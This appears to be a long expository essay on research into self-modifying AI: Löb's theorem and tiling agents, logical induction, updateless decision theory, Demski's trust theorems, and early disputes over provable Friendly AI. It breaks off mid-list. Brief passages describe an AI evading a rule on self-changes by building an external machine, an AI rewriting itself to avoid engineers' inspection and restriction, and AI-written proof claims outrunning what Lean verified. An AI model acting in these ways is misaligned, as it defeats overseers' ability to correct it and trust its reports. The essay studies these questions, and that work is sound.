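Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless chain of theories, U0, U1, U2 and so on, in which each theory could prove that the next one's theorems were true. The obvious version is inconsistent. Adding one to every index in a U0 proof turns it into a U1 proof, so U0 can prove that U1 proves everything U0 does. U0 also proves that U1's theorems are true, so it can prove that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

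They solved this by attaching a condition to each axiom. The axiom in Un is that the theorems of Un+1 are true provided that proof number n is not a proof of a contradiction in ordinary set theory. An agent can check any particular proof, so the condition never stops it. But raising all the indices in every possible proof would require knowing that every number meets the condition. That amounts to knowing that set theory is consistent, which the theories in the chain are too weak to prove.

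This lets the agents continue for ever without their theories falling below a minimum strength. However, U0 can prove that if the condition held for every number, the argument about raising the indices would succeed and U0 would contradict itself. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, and hence that set theory is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians think set theory is consistent. If such an agent's goal were to find a contradiction in set theory, it could prove that a long enough search would succeed, and it might search for ever.

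The paper's other solution adds a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. If the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided that κ is more than zero. This is enough for the parent to approve the successor. Because κ is unspecified, the theorems hold for any value, so people outside the system can take κ to be a billion, or any larger number, and conclude that the chain of agents is safe for that long. The agents cannot draw the same conclusion, because they cannot prove that κ is more than zero. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that reasoned this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both solutions as evidence that the obstacle was not absolute, and did not propose either as the basis of a real mind.

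In December 2013 Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano removed the false belief from the endless chain by requiring less trust in each successive theory. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes the new chain, in which each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. This is enough for a goal such as never destroying the world. Suppose the next theory proved that the world would survive at every future moment, but the world was going to end on a certain day. If the world is computable, a long enough calculation would show it ending, and the theory could prove the result of that calculation. The theory would then prove both that the world survives and that it doesn't, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove a false claim of this kind.

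The same argument does not cover a claim that something good will eventually happen. If such a claim is false, a finite calculation may never reveal this, because the event could always come later. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to some reward-based goals, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and is weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everything after the tenth step can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. An agent can therefore express "this plan is at least as good as that one" as a series of claims about finite periods, with an allowance for later rewards. If any of these claims were false, a finite calculation would reveal it.

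Weaver instead changed what an agent may act on. He added the word "assertible" to the theory, to describe a statement with a perfect rational justification. The theory can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It can prove, without contradicting itself, that all its theorems are assertible. An agent allowed to act on assertible statements could therefore rely on its successor's proofs.

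The theory has to give up the usual assumption that every statement is either assertible or not. It also leaves the designers to take the last step from "assertible" to "true" themselves. They have some reason to do so, since Weaver proved that if the original axioms are true, the theory never proves that a false arithmetic statement is assertible.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also fail by trusting its future proofs too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagined an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. It trusts its future proofs, so the goal seems secure either way, and it waits. It reasons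 the same way at every step and never presses the button.

The agent errs by relying on an endless chain of promises. With a deadline, the same reasoning would be correct. If the agent had to press the button by step 100, it could not justify waiting at step 100, so it would press the button then if it had not already. Waiting at step 99 would therefore be safe.

The weakening theories supply such a deadline. An agent that starts with T7 and presses the button by default can justify waiting at most seven times. When it reaches T0, it can no longer prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory throughout cannot justify waiting even once. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares regarded the Löbian obstacle as set theory's solution to the paradox.

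In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain of theories, each agent can rely on everything the next theory proves, including "the button will get pressed". With no deadline, each agent can therefore leave the job to its successor. Fallenstein and Christiano's chain prevents this by limiting that reliance to claims that a finite calculation could refute, which excludes the claim about the button. An agent using this chain presses the button immediately, but it cannot hand the job to a better machine even when that would be sensible. An early attempt to replace proofs with probabilities ran into almost the same paradox.

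The obstacle causes a further problem for Gödel machines. Such a machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is, but it cannot prove that its present theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could later prove anything, and might happen to prove that it should adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite would do strictly better.

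### Uncertainty and limited computing power

So far the agents have known everything relevant about their surroundings. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff next considered a successor with sensors, which would learn things its parent did not know. The parent could check that the successor would behave well for every combination of readings, but 30 on-off sensors have about a billion combinations. They found a more general argument, but it required the parent to reason in full set theory and each ancestor to use a stronger theory than the agent it built. They thought the method with κ could probably remove this new countdown, but they did not write out a proof.

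Probability caused a deeper problem because new evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion, whereas learning another fact never invalidates a logical proof. In logic, designers can therefore split an agent into a complex part that suggests actions with proofs and a simple part that checks the proofs, like the prover and checker that chip engineers use. If the checker works, the most harm the suggester can do is fail to present a good proof.

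This fails when the agent acts on expected values. Suppose it accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and somebody offers it $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. With no information about the coin, the bet is worth $30. If the suggester knows that the coin landed tails and withholds the fact, the checker will correctly calculate a value of $30 and approve a bet that is really worth $10. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could avoid this only by requiring the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before acting. Their agent could not even raise a probability from 70 per cent to 100 per cent, because the theory would then contain two contradictory values. They left the general problem open. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

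They also had no satisfactory rule for an agent with limited computing power. Suppose the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 2 × 10^15 units, and it finds an action worth 10^16. It could then adopt a plan with a 30 per cent chance of taking that action, a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of destroying 10^16 units. The expected utility is exactly 2 × 10^15, so the agent would accept this plan.

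The alternative was a rule like Schmidhuber's, which can let an agent accept a small improvement that ends its search for better ones. An agent could reliably pass either rule on to its successors and still behave terribly, so solving the Löbian obstacle would not have been enough.

### Whether the model resembles a real AI

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the paper, Yudkowsky described the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and defended it by comparison with chess. Given unlimited computing power, a program could play chess perfectly by following every possible game to its end and working backwards to find the best move in each position. No real computer can do this, and knowing how the program works is far from enough to build Deep Blue. But somebody who could not describe the unlimited program would be confused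 about chess and would have no hope of writing a practical one. Similarly, he thought that anybody who could not solve the simple problems in the paper must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held. In chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a practical program can be a version of the perfect one that searches fewer moves ahead. Nobody had shown that a practical self-modifying AI would be a cut-down version of an agent that proves theorems about its successors.

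A commenter named Jonah asked under the post why the paper's model was more likely to be relevant than one that treated a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. For all anybody knew, he argued, there might be 10^10 equally plausible models. He thought engineers usually narrowed down such possibilities by experiment, for example by finding that a material was too weak for any bridge. He also thought safety research would become much easier once people could see what kind of AI was coming. He guessed that it would consist of many interacting modules, like a human mind, and have no mathematically defined utility function. Keeping such a system's values stable, he thought, might require something completely unlike the paper's mathematics.

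Yudkowsky answered that ideas in computer science carry over from one design to another, so researchers don't have to pick the right design out of 10^10 before they can learn anything. He would also be interested if somebody showed how an economy could build another economy while preserving a fixed set of underlying prices. He would count it as progress, too, if a critic listed five important properties that the tiling design lacked. He compared copying the human mind to building some early flying machines with feathers and beaks, which did not fly very well.

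Jonah's guess about the form AI would take has held up better. The self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 rely on language models, which have no written utility function and no theory T. Yudkowsky's point about general ideas still partly holds, because the button story requires only an agent that trusts its own future reasoning, whether or not it uses formal proofs. But the story doesn't show that an agent that reasons informally is likely to fail this way; people put things off, but they also notice that they are doing so.

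Even a proof-based AI might not always meet the Löbian obstacle. The multiplier proof in the first section followed what the circuit did, without assuming that whatever a theory proves is true. An AI could restrict itself to successors that it could analyse in the same way. This becomes difficult if those successors will design others, because the first AI in a series cannot analyse the millionth, which a far more intelligent machine will have designed. The first AI would need a general argument that each generation builds only safe successors because it acts only on valid proofs, and that argument meets the obstacle.

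Designers could instead require every successor to keep the original checker and theory. The AI would then only have to confirm that the new code still contained them, and the designers would vouch for the theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that the obstacle is easy to avoid if an agent has one rule for changes to itself and another for actions in the outside world. They objected that the agent could evade the rule on self-changes by building an external machine to make the forbidden changes. The agent also might never be able to improve its logic. A fixed checker might still be acceptable for an early AI that people could prevent from building other machines, but it would be much less secure during a takeoff.

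Researchers are still studying these questions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs that refer to their own descriptions, much as L does, to study the limits of requiring agents to verify a modification before adopting it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tiling agents as work on how agents might justify trusting successors they cannot fully simulate. It treats as an open question how safeguards can last when people or machines repeatedly revise an improvement process based on language models.

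Research on programming languages offers a more practical proposal. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that if every change a program makes to itself must carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. This might suit the Python code that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit, because programmers can specify what much of that code should do. Applying it to the language model inside those agents would be far harder.

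## Trusting one's own future reasoning without proof

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving in general that its theorems are true, but an agent can still be very confident that they are. Mathematicians cannot prove that set theory is free of contradictions without assuming something stronger, yet they rely on it and expect to keep doing so. Starting in 2013, researchers at MIRI tried to describe this kind of confidence precisely enough for an AI to have it.

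### Probabilities about probabilities

The first attempt was *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft from June 2013 by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. Ordinary logic cannot give a theory a fully accurate word for "true", because somebody could use it to write the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". The draft replaced truth with probability. Its system gives a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself, and obeys a reflection principle for any two fractions a and b:

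If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Suppose the system gives a conjecture a probability of 70 per cent. It is then certain that this probability lies between 69 and 71 per cent, and between 69.99 and 70.01. The same holds for any margin above zero, however small, but the system is not certain that the probability is exactly 70 per cent.

The system avoids the liar paradox because it knows its own probabilities only approximately. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than 0.8". If P(L) were 0.7, the system would be certain that P(L) was below 0.8 and therefore certain of L, so P(L) would be 1, not 0.7. If P(L) were 0.9, the system would be certain that L was false, so P(L) would be 0. The only value left is exactly 0.8. The system is then certain that P(L) lies between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but assigns only 80 per cent probability to its being below 0.8. If the principle required exact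 self-knowledge, the system would be certain that P(L) equals 0.8 and therefore that L is false, so P(L) would have to be 0 as well as 0.8.

The draft proved that such probabilities exist, but not that any computer could calculate them, and Demski and colleagues describe the system as computationally infeasible. The system gives every theorem a probability of 1, however long the shortest proof, so further reasoning would not help it. Knowing one's opinions also doesn't provide a reason to trust them, since a forecaster may know that she is 99 per cent sure of rain and still be wrong half the time.

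### Successors that nobody can predict

*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, took up the Vingean principle from the tiling work, that an agent must be able to approve a successor without foreseeing its actions. The agent must therefore base its trust on something more general, such as how the successor makes its choices. Fallenstein and Soares studied the problem in formal logic because it was the best available model of very reliable reasoning, though they did not expect a real AI to prove theorems about everything it did.

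An agent in this position is uncertain in two ways. The dam program from the tiling problem may be uncertain how much rain will fall, and ordinary probability theory explains how it should update its estimate when the readings arrive. Even with its successor's code in memory, it may also be uncertain what that code will do with a given reading, because it has not had time to work it out.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which nobody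 can be before calculating the digit.

### A market in unproved theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard based on betting. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The system's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must buy or sell the share, so 50 per cent means 50 cents. Each day, a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes new theorems, and the system sets new prices.

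A trader can get rich from bad prices. Suppose the system prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, her shares might turn out to be worthless, but she never risks more than $5. After that, every share is sure to pay $1, so she makes 50 cents on each. By day 1,000 she has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and her profit can keep growing without limit.

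A logical inductor is a system against which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. A strategy is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out each day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Traders can profit from inconsistent prices even if the sentences they buy shares in are never proved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the process then proves "A or B", her shares are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is ever proved. The inductor has to remove such opportunities, which gradually makes its beliefs consistent with each other.

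The inductor also has to notice patterns before anyone proves them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. A trader who spotted the pattern could buy underpriced shares in "output number n is 0, 1 or 2" and wait for each calculation to finish. To avoid being exploited, the inductor must eventually price the nth share close to $1 by day n, even if the calculation will take centuries longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, as is probably the case, the price of a share in "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

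Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can do all this. Their program goes through the possible traders, combines more of them each day into one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader would not want to buy or sell. Such prices exist only because the rules require every trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. For example, a trader in shares of "My price is below 50 cents" who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money whatever the price was. If she has to move gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which she does neither.

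### What the inductor expects of itself

A logical inductor handles liar sentences much as the 2013 system does, but it learns to do so. If it is given a new sentence each day of the form "Today's probability for this sentence is below 80 per cent", the probabilities it assigns get closer and closer to 80 per cent.

The inductor also comes to trust the theory in which its theorems are proved. If the theory is consistent, the inductor's probability that no proof of a contradiction exists within a certain length approaches 1, even when that length grows as fast as any computable function of the day. Its probability that the theory is consistent without any limit on length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the theory can neither prove nor refute that statement. An agent's proof checker only ever checks finite proofs, so this provides much of the confidence that the tiling agents lacked,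 though not all of it, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

The result closest to the tiling problem is the self-trust theorem. Roughly, if the inductor asks today how likely φ is, supposing that on some later day it will give φ a probability above p, the answer is at least p:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The symbol ≳ means "at least, with an error that shrinks to nothing as the days go on".

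The inductor can trust its future reasoning without already agreeing with the conclusion. Suppose it now gives a conjecture a probability of 1 per cent. It can still hold that the conjecture is at least 95 per cent likely if it ever comes to give it a probability of 95 per cent, as long as it now puts the chance of that happening at no more than about 1.05 per cent (0.01 divided by 0.95). By Löb's theorem, a formal theory that accepted the corresponding claim about its own proofs would have to prove the conjecture immediately.

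A related theorem shows that the inductor's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by the chance it assigns to each. If it assigns a 20 per cent chance to ending up at 90 per cent and an 80 per cent chance to ending up at 5 per cent, it should now be at 22 per cent. Any predictable average rise would already be included in its current estimate.

Self-trust has to allow for one exception. Let φ be the sentence that the inductor will later assign φ a probability below 50 per cent. If that later probability is exactly 50 per cent, φ is false, so an inductor that trusted its later self completely would be mistaken. The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually over a tiny range just above p. Given that its later probability will be exactly 50 per cent, the inductor assigns φ a probability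 near zero, but given only that it will be extremely close to 50 per cent, the inductor assigns about 50 per cent.

### No guarantee on any particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power because it has to consider an ever-growing collection of possible traders, and it cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Nearly all its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

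This last limitation is serious for anybody who wants to certify an AI before takeoff. If somebody sets all a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, it still satisfies the definition, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of bad days, so a system could hold absurd beliefs for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor. We therefore can't tell from the fact that a system is a logical inductor whether to trust it on the day it rewrites itself.

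High confidence in each rewrite would not be enough for a long series of them, because small risks accumulate. An agent would do better with 99 per cent confidence in a single general claim, such as "every rewrite this checker approves preserves the goals". Logical induction lets an agent assign a probability to such a claim, but does not guarantee that the probability will be accurate by the time the agent needs it.

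The self-trust theorem covers what the same reasoner will believe after more thought. It does not address goals, so it leaves open the question for Friendly AI, which was what a rewritten reasoner would want.

### MIRI changes direction

MIRI did not turn logical induction into a design for an AI. In 2017 it began a separate line of research, which it announced in November 2018 and kept mostly private. At the end of 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. Meanwhile, its theorists continued to study agents and self-trust.

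In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It said alignment research had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, so it would argue for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. Later that year its theoretical group left to continue its work independently.

MIRI made a large retreat from its original plan because it lacked time, not because it had discovered that the mathematics could not work. It had demanded something like proof, but now doubted that anybody would have an adequate theory before somebody built the machine.

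A few people continued the research. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) revisits a program that accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself safe, and restores its self-trust with a small change to the rule. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, turned to agents that weigh probabilities. Grants and donations funded his work in 2025 and 2026, according to his *Understanding trust project update* (2026).

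### Agents with no reason to change

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, examines when an agent would have no motive to rewrite itself. Under the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same AI at different times, or a person and an AI.

Many ordinary ways of deciding fail this test in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, though, being the kind of agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that would refuse would therefore want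 to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes that motive. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it pays the $10 without rewriting itself.

Dai's first version chooses one response at a time, so the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press either a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may then press red twice and get $5 instead of $10. His second version avoids this by choosing a single plan that covers every possible situation.

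For the second version, Demski and colleagues easily proved that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found the result unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to leave some of its thinking until a decision arises. Their main theorem therefore concerns the first version. *Tiling Without Omniscience* later cites it as the third theorem of "DHR25".

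The dam program can illustrate the proof. In the morning, it evaluates a change to itself that would make it open the spillway halfway if the river is high that evening.

1. The alteration is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone and then happening to open the spillway halfway in the evening. Suppose that is worth 90 units.
2. This cannot be worth more than the best available combination of a morning action and an evening action. Suppose that is worth 100.
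3. The program knows the rule by which it will choose in the evening, and it expects that choice to achieve the full 100.
4. Leaving its evening self alone is therefore worth at least as much as the alteration.

The program only needs information about how it will decide in the evening, not what it will do. The result therefore meets the Vingean requirement, and it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because the program never has to prove that its own proofs are true.

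The steps assume that each self-modification changes exactly one response and cannot trigger further modifications, and that the agent's surroundings are fair, meaning that a rewrite has no effects beyond the behaviour it produces. They also assume that the agent knows its own decision rule and never falls into traps like the one with the buttons. The fifth assumption is that the agent expects, as in step 3, that its later choice will be worth as much as the best combination, which Demski and colleagues call "faith in joint argmax".

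That last assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. If the dam program expected its evening self to achieve only 80, it would have good reason to make the alteration and secure 90. The assumption nearly gives the agent the foresight that the Vingean principle was meant to rule out.

Fairness may also fail in practice. Engineers might inspect an AI's internal workings and restrict it when they dislike what they find, however well it has behaved. The AI's code would then affect what happens to it independently of its behaviour, so it might gain by rewriting itself. The theorem does not cover that case, although many people would like to supervise AIs this way.

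A larger gap separates the theorem from Yudkowsky's original problem, which was to protect an AI's goals from errors as it made itself more capable. Demski's agent already chooses the best action by its own estimates, so a faster or cleverer algorithm would gain it nothing, and its modifications always work as intended. The theorem gives conditions under which the agent has no reason to change, but it doesn't show that an agent that keeps improving will keep its goals.

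A 2025 follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, removed one of these simplifications. It gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, rather than treating self-modifications as a special class of actions whose effects are certain. This is more realistic, since a dam program could damage itself by flooding its own control room. In his project update, Demski called the paper an incremental improvement. Scott Garrabrant came up with the idea of letting different instances of the agent communicate. Demski writes in his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) that his first informal sketch of the proof was wrong.

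### Errors that vanish on average

Logical induction fits badly with updateless decisions, although it might seem the natural way to make these agents realistic because it describes a reasoner that has not finished thinking. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues suggested extra conditions that might solve the problem and conjectured that a better theorem would follow. In *Coherent care* (2026), Demski still considered the need for suitable starting beliefs a real drawback of the updateless approach.

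*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated note that builds on both papers, weakens the assumption about faith instead. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so modifying itself can look at most ε better to the agent than staying as it is. If the dam program underestimates the value of its later choice by 2 units, for example, it can overrate a self-modification by at most 2 units relative to making no change.

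The note then considers an agent that learns from repeated decisions. Under further conditions, the agent's average preference for self-modification falls to zero. This replaces the unrealistic requirement of perfect foresight with one that a learning system might meet.

However, the average error can fall to zero while errors continue for ever. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers to modify itself on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The fraction of bad days approaches zero, but the first billion days contain more than 31,000 of them. If one bad modification could be permanent, the quantity to control is not the average but the chance of any failure in the whole series, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's arithmetic.

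The conditions that let the agent learn may also be absent or unsafe to meet. One version of the result requires the agent's possible choices to have a convenient structure, which the world may not supply. In the other, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions repeatedly, though less and less often. It need not make an irreversible self-modification to learn how valuable that modification is, because the fairness assumption lets it measure the resulting behaviour directly. But a program that controlled a dam this way would eventually close all the gates during a flood.

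### Trust between people and machines

Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, describes a model closer to the work of AI companies. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. The page also sets a more modest standard than the institute once did. According to the page, it is impossible to prove absolute safety mathematically from no assumptions, and researchers should state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion.

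This is closer to what people would need before a takeoff, because the earlier theorems mostly concerned an AI's trust in itself, which doesn't help if its goals are bad. The AI's stability would be worth having if people had good grounds for trusting its judgement about what they value.

The new model has produced drafts but no finished theorem. In *What comes with cheap math*, Demski (2026) describes two months of work with Anson Berns in which AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote proofs and checked them in Lean, a program that accepts only valid formal proofs. He had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the exact statements they proved, and was instead studying the arguments in ordinary mathematical language. He had several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed in English and what Lean had verified.

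Demski pointed out that it is easy to get the theorem one wants by adding assumptions, and that Lean cannot check whether a model of the world is a good one. Proofs had become easy to produce, so the bottleneck was now human judgement about what to prove. He expected to need at least a couple more weeks to write a rough draft that he had checked himself.

He also listed what the model left out. It uses a simple decision theory that does not include the updateless approach, and it does not account for self-fulfilling predictions. It also covers only whether an AI's training aims at the right goal. An AI can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards, so even a sound theorem of this kind would not show that the trained AI deserved the trust.

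## The dispute over whether Friendliness could be proved

Long before MIRI gave up its original plan, people who shared its worries about AI doubted that anyone could prove an AI Friendly. Some thought a proof was mathematically impossible. Others thought it would come too late or establish the wrong thing. The institute's replies from 2006 to 2013 show that its writers meant something weaker by "provably" than many critics supposed.

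### Legg's argument from incompleteness

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, argued in blog posts in 2006 that Friendly AI was unprovable. According to Nintil's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, he had a sketch of a proof, but it wasn't solid. According to a commenter on the post, Legg reasoned that a proof that an AI was both powerful and safe would also prove that it was powerful, which is impossible to prove for reasons related to Gödel's theorems.

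A theorem that did hold up, from Legg's doctoral thesis, shows where such a limit comes from. It concerns programs that learn to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. Producing that sequence takes only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, and a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits must be at least about a million bits long.

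Every set of true axioms also has a limit on how complex it can prove a particular string or program to be. Suppose such a set could prove that no program shorter than a million bits produces some particular string. A short program could search through all the proofs until it found one of this kind, and then print the string. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the proven statement would be false. The axioms therefore cannot prove that a particular predictor handles every sequence up to some complexity far above the limit, because this would prove that the predictor itself exceeds the limit. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors exist but that mathematical analysis cannot discover them.

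This is a real limit, but a useful AI only has to predict the things it encounters, not every sequence of a given complexity. The commenter on Nintil's post also suggested assuming that the AI is powerful and proving only that it would then be safe. For example, a proof that the scoring rule survives a rewrite in the planning program from the section on chips holds regardless of how well the program predicts.

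The blogger replied that there was a big gap between results about simple agents in simple games and a proof about a complete AI. That was a fair description of the research in 2016, but it suggests that a proof would be difficult, whereas Legg had tried to show that one was impossible.

### Rice's theorem and the choice of design

A broader argument for impossibility starts from Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

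The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran it on its own code and then did the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer was that it would stop and stopping if the answer was that it would run forever.

Suppose an inspection program could always tell whether the software controlling a dam would ever close all the gates in a flood. For any program P, one could write dam software that keeps the gates at their safe setting while it runs P, but closes them all in the next flood if P ever stops. This software is dangerous if P stops and safe if P runs for ever, so the inspection program could tell whether P stops. Turing showed that no program can do this for every P. The same construction works for "harms people" or any other description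 of bad behaviour. An AI choosing its successor from among all possible programs therefore could not have a perfect way of telling the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky answered in 2006 that engineers choose designs they can understand rather than working with arbitrary programs. The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. It allows one that sometimes returns "don't know", and designers can rely on such a checker if they reject every program it can't settle. This will exclude many safe programs, which may reduce performance but not safety.

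The dam's engineers could, for example, accept only software that sends its orders through a small separate controller. The controller opens the spillway whenever the reservoir is 95 per cent full, whatever the rest of the software recommends. If the spillway can carry the largest possible flood, the engineers can prove that the reservoir will never overflow. They can do this without knowing anything about the rest of the software, including whether it ever stops.

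Powell (2009) gave a different answer on the SL4 mailing list, in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, by pointing out that Turing's result applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states. Without new input, it must either stop within that many steps or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so an inspector could in principle find out which. But a single kilobyte has about 10^2466 states. The restriction to finite machines is therefore correct but makes no practical difference, unlike the restriction to well-chosen designs, which makes a large one.

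Rice's theorem therefore does not show that a Friendly AI is unprovable. But the small controller can be proved safe because the danger is a water level, which an engineer can measure and specify. Nobody knows of a similar quantity for the harm a superintelligence might do. Yudkowsky's answer also limits designers to the kinds of AI they can reason about, while their competitors can build anything that works.

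### Legg on finishing first

Legg raised the problem of competitors in 2008, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design to miss important things, and he expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought the institute was unlikely to finish first because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it didn't finish first, he thought its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

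Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that getting somewhere faster was pointless without knowing that it was a good place to be. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that Friendliness was an extra task. He wrote that "Do the right thing" was not a module that programmers could add to an AI, because "it is the AI". He regarded Friendly AI research as ordinary AI research with the unstable designs ruled out. He also thought researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals entirely.

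This doesn't answer Legg's question about what would happen if somebody else finished first, though it may be good advice for solving a hard problem. In the copy of the thread on Overcoming Bias, he summed up his position as wanting to maximise the safety of the first powerful AI, since that was probably the one that mattered. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had not considered safety at all.

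The respondent came surprisingly close to agreeing with him. A plan with a known 1 per cent chance of success would, the respondent said, count as a design for Friendly AI, if not a very good one, and people should use it if disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely. On those figures the plan would raise humanity's chances tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Yudkowsky had recommended comparing risks in this way in 2001, but was giving up that approach in the post above. The respondent also described such a plan as "provably" safe with a 1 per cent chance, which shows how loosely the institute's sympathisers sometimes used the word.

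Legg's forecast has held up well. The companies that now lead the field did not wait for a theory of Friendliness, and in 2024 MIRI itself said that alignment research had gone too slowly. But his forecast is about who will build the AI, so it is not evidence that an AI built sooner will be safe.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, knew the institute well. In 2008 it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, and for a time he held the title of its Director of Research. In 2010 he wrote a critical post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which also appeared on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The idea in question was that anyone who moves towards advanced AI without a design for "provably non-dangerous" AI is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had never seen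 anybody set out a clear argument for this, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge into something with little or no respect for them.
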